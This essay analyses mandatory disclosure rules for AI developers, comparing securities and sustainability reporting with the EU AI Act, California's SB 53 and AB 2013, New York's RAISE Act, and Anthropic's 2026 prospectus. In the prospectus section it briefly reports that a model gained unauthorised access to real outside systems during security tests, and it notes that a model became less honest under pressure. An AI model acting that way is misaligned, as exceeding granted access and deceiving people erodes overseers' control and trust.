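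A disclosure rule can even reduce what investors know. Since 2000 the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure has forbidden American companies to give important information to selected analysts or large shareholders without telling everyone. Leuz and Wysocki report that the rule put investors on a more equal footing, but that less information was then available about some firms, particularly smaller and technology firms. This seems to have happened mainly because fewer analysts followed some firms. If a similar rule barred AI developers from privately sharing information with governments and large customers, they might publish that information or stop sharing it.

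### Sustainability reports

Share prices can't reflect every kind of harm. A factory that emits carbon dioxide without paying for it may harm many people without becoming a worse investment. Sustainability reports, which describe a company's effects on the environment and society, are therefore a closer parallel to AI safety reports than financial accounts are.

Regulators have taken two approaches to mandatory disclosure. Under the narrow one, companies must disclose whatever could affect their own finances, such as the risk of a flood at a plant. Under the broad one, known as "double materiality", they must also disclose their effects on other people, whether or not those effects cost the company anything. The EU took the broad approach in its Non-Financial Reporting Directive, which from 2017 covered large companies with more than 500 employees.

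Sustainability reporting in the United States was largely voluntary, and the reports looked a lot like the AI industry's documents. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which wrote voluntary standards for companies, found in 2017 that 83 per cent of companies registered with the SEC disclosed some sustainability information, but about half of registered companies used boilerplate language. Investors complained that they could not compare or check the reports.

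A mandate would not easily solve this. The subjects differ between industries, and many of the effects have no natural unit of measurement. An accountant can put a dollar value on a factory or a patent, but not on workers' safety or the health of a river. Companies can respond to a broad mandate with more boilerplate, and some readers have little experience with corporate reports.

Mandatory financial disclosure is meant to help investors choose, whereas broad sustainability reporting mandates are meant to embarrass or encourage companies into behaving better. Leuz and Wysocki observe that lawmakers increasingly use disclosure this way instead of directly forbidding or requiring conduct, and that there is little evidence on whether companies change their behaviour. One known danger is that a company may improve the number it reports without improving what the number is supposed to measure.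 Another is that it may sell a controversial business to an owner who doesn't have to report.

### Conditions for a mandate that works

No study has tested each feature of securities regulation separately, so any list of what made it work is partly a judgement. The features below were present where mandates clearly helped investors, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Investors can compare two firms' profits line by line because every company reports in money and under shared definitions. The European evidence suggests that a shared standard has little effect on its own, but investors and inspectors probably couldn't use accounts without one. Of the facts that AI developers withhold, training compute is the closest to having such a standard, because it is already measured in FLOP. Safety results are much further from having one, because developers choose different tests.

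The 1964 law required audited accounts, and many private firms that face no such duty buy audits to get better terms from lenders. Breuer's results show that the cost burdens small firms most. The largest AI developers could easily afford the fee, but they would have difficulty finding auditors who know how to check a safety claim.

Liability gives investors a reason to believe what they read. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, they can sue a company that misleads them or knowingly withholds important facts. Theory doesn't settle how large the damages should be. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) models managers who receive news at random times between compulsory reports, and finds that higher damages can lead them to disclose everything rather than disclose sparingly. Dye's model of a single sale reached the opposite conclusion. Shareholders can measure their loss by the fall in the share price,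 but someone harmed by an AI model would often have no comparable measure.

The strongest evidence is for enforcement, and it comes from the five European countries and Japan. Enforcement requires a public agency with enough staff to inspect accounts before anything goes wrong. Countries without such an agency gained little from adopting the same rules as their neighbours.

Finally, someone has to set a price that responds to the disclosure. Even then the benefit depends on the market, and *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making* (2026) finds in a model that disclosure improves liquidity most where few dealers compete. In 2021, the SEC's rule took away public quotes for firms that did not disclose, which added a penalty whether or not investors treated their silence as a bad sign. A regulator could add a similar penalty for AI developers by letting government agencies buy only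 models with complete documentation.

If a safety report shows that a model could help someone make a pathogen, shareholders will react only to the part of the risk that could hurt the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. A mandate to publish such results needs another audience with the power to respond, such as a regulator that can delay a release or an insurer that can raise the developer's premium.

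## What disclosure requirements for AI developers have produced so far

The European Union and several American states now have laws that make AI developers publish information or report it to a government. The oldest of these duties began in August 2025, and New York's begin in January 2027. Four of the laws cover most of what the developers of large models must disclose:

| Law | In force | What developers publish | What they report to a government | Largest fine |
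| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | summary of training data | technical documents on request; serious incidents, for the most powerful models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| California AB 2013 | January 2026 | summary of training data | nothing | none of its own |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | safety framework; report on each new model | serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
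| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | safety framework; report on each new model | registration; serious incidents | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Training-data summaries

California's AB 2013 requires generative AI developers of any size to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve subjects, including how they acquired the data and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The EU requires a "sufficiently detailed summary", and the European Commission's template for it is more specific than California's list. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and the web domains they scraped most. They have until August 2027 to comply for models on sale in Europe by August 2025.

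*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the first summaries as vague. OpenAI's summary for California lists public internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, human labellers and users. OpenAI had already volunteered the first two in its 2023 report on GPT-4, so the law has added three categories, none of them surprising. The summary still discloses more than the phrase "diverse datasets" in the card for GPT-6 Astra, but an author can't learn from it whether OpenAI used a particular book. IBM told the transparency index team far more in 2025, when no law required it to.

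The incentives explain this fairly well. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so California would have to sue under its general law against unfair business practices. In Europe, the largest fine for a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would be about $138 million. In the earlier example of 100,000 pirated books, publishing the list cost the developer $210 million more than staying silent, so paying the fine would be cheaper. The Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw a model from the European market. That would hurt the developer much more, but the Commission would probably hesitate to do it over an incomplete summary.

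xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. If a summary like OpenAI's satisfies the law, the trade-secret argument is weak, because a rival could do nothing with such a summary. The argument would be stronger if California insisted on real detail. The appeal may therefore matter most for how much detail a regulator can safely demand.

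### Three gaps in data laws

The most thorough criticism of these laws comes from people who favour disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in rules about training data. Two of the ten researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

Shen and colleagues call the first problem a specification gap, meaning that the required disclosure can't achieve the law's goal. They rank disclosures by how much access they give to the data:

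| What the developer provides | What an outsider can learn |
| --- | --- |
| A description of the data and how the developer acquired it | whether the data includes personal information, for example |
| Yes-or-no answers about particular documents | whether one book or web page is in the data |
| Samples or parts of the data | what some of the data looks like |
| All the data | everything, including overlap with test questions |

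The rules on personal information in AB 2013 and the AI Act require developers only to describe their training data. A description may help a customer avoid a product, but it doesn't let people check whether the developer used their personal information.

Copyright disclosures have the same problem. California requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes copyrighted material, and any developer that scrapes the web must answer yes, because almost every web page is under copyright. If every developer gives the same answer, readers learn nothing by comparing them. An author needs to know whether the data includes a particular book. But a service that answered such questions could create almost as much legal risk for a developer as publishing the full list, because a law firm could submit hundreds of thousands of titles. Requiring people to prove that they own a work before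 asking about it would reduce that risk.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone can check. Shen and colleagues compare data summaries with American nutrition labels, which are already hard to police. A laboratory can at least measure the fat in a salad dressing, but nobody can reliably work out a model's training data by querying the model, because it can memorise a passage without repeating it. Querying also can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or what the developer paid its data workers.

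Omissions are especially hard to detect. Outsiders have methods for testing whether a model learned from a dataset the developer lists, but they don't know what to test for when the developer leaves one out. Complaints may have to come from suppliers, workers or customers who know that a summary is false. Until inspectors can examine the data itself, a training-data summary is closer to an unverifiable claim than to verifiable disclosure, even though a law requires it.

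The third gap is between publishing information and changing what developers do. Shen and colleagues cite research finding that most people can't understand or use the mass of information that mandates produce. Unlike a shopper who reads a food label and can buy a different product, an author who discovers their book in a training set can only sue or complain.

Orr argues that even a complete list of sources would not be enough, because it would not explain why a developer chose its data. Nobody outside the companies knows how their web crawlers decide which pages to collect, and research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked pages in English. The criticism is fair, but a developer's stated reasons are even harder to check than a list of sources, and a developer could meet a requirement to explain its choices with a statement that sounds good but reveals little.

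Shen and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require more disclosure, or researchers could develop ways to check a developer's claims while revealing less of the data. The second option would suit developers better because their rivals would learn less.

### Safety reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at advanced AI (Tran, *Governing Frontier AI*, 2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The strictest requirements apply to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, and how much outsiders were involved. According to Bot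 Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's law uses the same thresholds.

SB 53 improves on voluntary practice most clearly in timing, because it requires the report by the day of release. A delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro or xAI's with Grok 4 would now break the law if the law covered the model. The requirement to explain changes to safety frameworks should also help, since companies have often weakened these frameworks without clearly saying so. Zhu's count of such revisions includes years before the law began, so it can't show whether the companies' explanations have improved.

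SB 53 also limits developers' freedom to decide which models count as frontier by setting a compute threshold. OpenAI had justified releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card by saying it wasn't a frontier model. However, only the developer knows exactly how much compute it used. When a company files a report for a frontier model, the public can infer only that the model's total compute was probably above 10²⁶ FLOP, since a careful company may file for a smaller model.

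The revenue threshold is also slow to cover fast-growing companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic's 2024 revenue as $386 million. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 4, the company would not have counted as a large developer.

The long system cards of 2026 contain much more than these laws require. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, so it didn't require Anthropic to report that its model had become less honest under pressure. The law mainly makes it harder for the leading developers to abandon their existing disclosures. It should have more effect on large companies that publish little, such as xAI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

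California lets developers design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives the government ways to check it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi and a dozen other contributors, explains that SB 53 aims to produce evidence for later policy and finds that California still needs more capacity to test and assess models. Some of the contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives SB 53 reports, so the report is well informed but not detached.

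So far, California relies more on trusting AI developers' disclosures than on verifying them. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, but Illinois does under SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Large developers in Illinois must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and send directors a quarterly summary of the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

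California passed two AI audit laws in 2026, which the governor's office described as the first such standards in the country (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). One creates a class of state-approved auditors whom developers may hire, and a court could consider their audits if a developer were later sued over harm from its AI. The other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In September the governor ordered state agencies to make recommendations on mandatory verification.

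### What only governments see

Some of the most important disclosures under these laws never reach the public. In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, but the state's public-records law doesn't apply to the reports. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It keeps the reports confidential too, but will publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027. In Europe, a developer must record the compute used to train a general-purpose model, a figure Epoch AI has to estimate, and give it to the Commission on request.

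New York's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident that hurt nobody might therefore never be reported, even to the regulator.

The federal government has gone further in obtaining information privately. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to a licensing system, although the order denies creating one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about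 the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

This secrecy makes the framework much less useful to customers. If everyone knew that the government tested every leading model for its ability to help with biological weapons and blocked any that scored above a published limit, a model's release would prove that it had scored below the limit, even if the score stayed secret. Without a published standard, a release could mean that the model passed, that officials ran out of time, or that nobody tested for that danger.

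Securities law also lets companies disclose information to the government before the public, but only temporarily. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and published the full document on 26 October. After the review, the SEC publishes its staff's questions and the company's answers. An AI law could similarly delay the publication of incident reports, which would give developers time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it.

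Federal policy also threatens the state laws. KPMG (2026) warns that the government may challenge some of them under Executive Order 14365 on national AI policy, and the Justice Department has a task force for such cases, which is targeting California's laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself; that requires a court ruling or an act of Congress. In November 2026, SB 53 was still in force and New York was opening registration. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that regulators are converging on published safety frameworks despite federal opposition, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

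Four senators, two from each party, introduced a federal alternative on 24 September. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The commission would have more enforcement experience than New York's new office, and a single federal standard would spare developers from following several state laws. The bill has not become law, and its value would depend on whether it replaced the state laws with stronger or weaker requirements.

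### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October prospectus contains much that its voluntary reports don't. The company earned no points for compute in the 2025 transparency index, but Parekh calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying by revenue gives about $0.9 billion and $5.6 billion, a roughly sixfold rise in five quarters.

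The document also lists the suppliers of Anthropic's computing capacity and the payments it has promised them, including about $161 billion for five-year leases of Google's AI chips through the chipmaker Broadcom and about $115 billion to Google Cloud. Competitors can now look up the scale of Anthropic's plans. But securities law has not led to disclosure of each model's training compute, the figure Our World in Data wants.

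Some of this information had come out earlier through other companies' filings. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written while the draft was still confidential, notes that a SpaceX filing disclosed Anthropic's contract to buy $1.25 billion of compute a month from xAI. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon's quarterly report recorded $8 billion of investment in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and described a credit line that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity. This is a clear case of the externality in disclosure. A developer that doesn't have to publish its accounts can lose some of its secrecy because its suppliers and investors must publish theirs.

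*Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the prospectus defends Anthropic's training data practices as fair use and warns of copyright liability. Investors need to know how much the company might have to pay, which doesn't require a list of books. The filing therefore publicises the legal risk but gives authors little new evidence.

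The safety disclosures are more surprising. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic told investors about incidents in which its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. If these incidents injured nobody, New York's reporting rule would probably not have covered them. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. On revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, that would be about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. A system card would not normally include such a figure, because it covers one model's behaviour in tests.

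A prospectus has weaknesses as a safety report. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. This encourages companies to mention every danger without estimating how likely it is. Anthropic's 94 pages of risk factors include the possibility that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what safety would cost Anthropic. The system card is much better for a reader who wants to know how a model behaves, since it gives test results and rates.

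Investors were not put off by the disclosed risks. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, and its shares jumped on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors may have already known about the risks or judged them small. But a share price is a poor measure of extinction risk, because shareholders can't profit from having predicted extinction.

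Anthropic's October filing omitted its third-quarter results, and some readers accused the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and the company would have to add the figures before selling shares. Readers could check this explanation against the legal timetable, but they have no such timetable to consult when an AI developer leaves a test result out of a system card.

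The law applies to only some developers. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, and Parekh expects OpenAI to follow in 2027, but Midjourney and Mistral have no plans to go public, which would force them to publish a prospectus. Google and Amazon already file accounts, but AI is only part of each company's much larger business.

### How the AI laws compare with securities law

AI laws have only the beginnings of each condition that was present where securities mandates worked:

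| Condition | Companies listed on US exchanges | AI developers in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared format | accounts in money, under common definitions | EU template for data; no common safety tests |
| Outside checks | compulsory audits | compulsory under Illinois's law; optional in California |
| Liability | fines, criminal charges and shareholders' lawsuits | mostly fines |
| Enforcement | an agency dating from 1934 | European enforcement since August; New York still hiring |
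| Audience that can respond | investors, through the share price | regulators and large customers, with partial information |

The SEC doesn't vouch for the documents it reviews. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Investors rely on auditors and on their right to sue. By contrast, only the attorney general can sue under California's SB 53, so a customer or an injured bystander can't use it to recover losses from a misleading safety report.

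The state fines are also tiny for the companies they cover. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, so it earned SB 53's maximum fine for one violation about every eleven minutes. New York can fine a repeat offender $3 million (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), or about 34 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A public accusation by an attorney general might cost a developer far more than the fine, especially with business customers. But deterrence would then depend mostly on publicity, and on a regulator with enough staff to notice the violation.

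Enforcement is the weakest point so far. The European countries that gained from new accounting rules had stepped up enforcement at the same time. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Both have at least six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, but checking a developer's risk assessment takes specialists whom the developers also want to hire.

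The laws largely let developers choose which dangers to test for, so there is still some risk that a duty to publish results discourages the tests most likely to produce bad ones. Requiring an audit would not settle which tests a developer should run. A financial auditor can add up the same sales and debts as the company, but a safety auditor would first have to decide whether the company had looked for the right dangers.

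Researchers would have trouble using the staggered start dates for the kind of comparison that economists have made with securities laws. Developers usually publish one system card for the whole world, so a reader in New York has been getting the California version since January 2026. Comparing developers just above the FLOP and revenue thresholds with those just below them is more promising. The transparency index could supply the scores once it has an edition that covers models released under these laws.

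California's first summary of incident reports, due from January 2027, will be an early test of the private reporting rules. A low number could mean that serious incidents are rare, that developers missed them, or that developers decided they fell outside the definition. The state can only tell these apart if it examines some developers that reported nothing.
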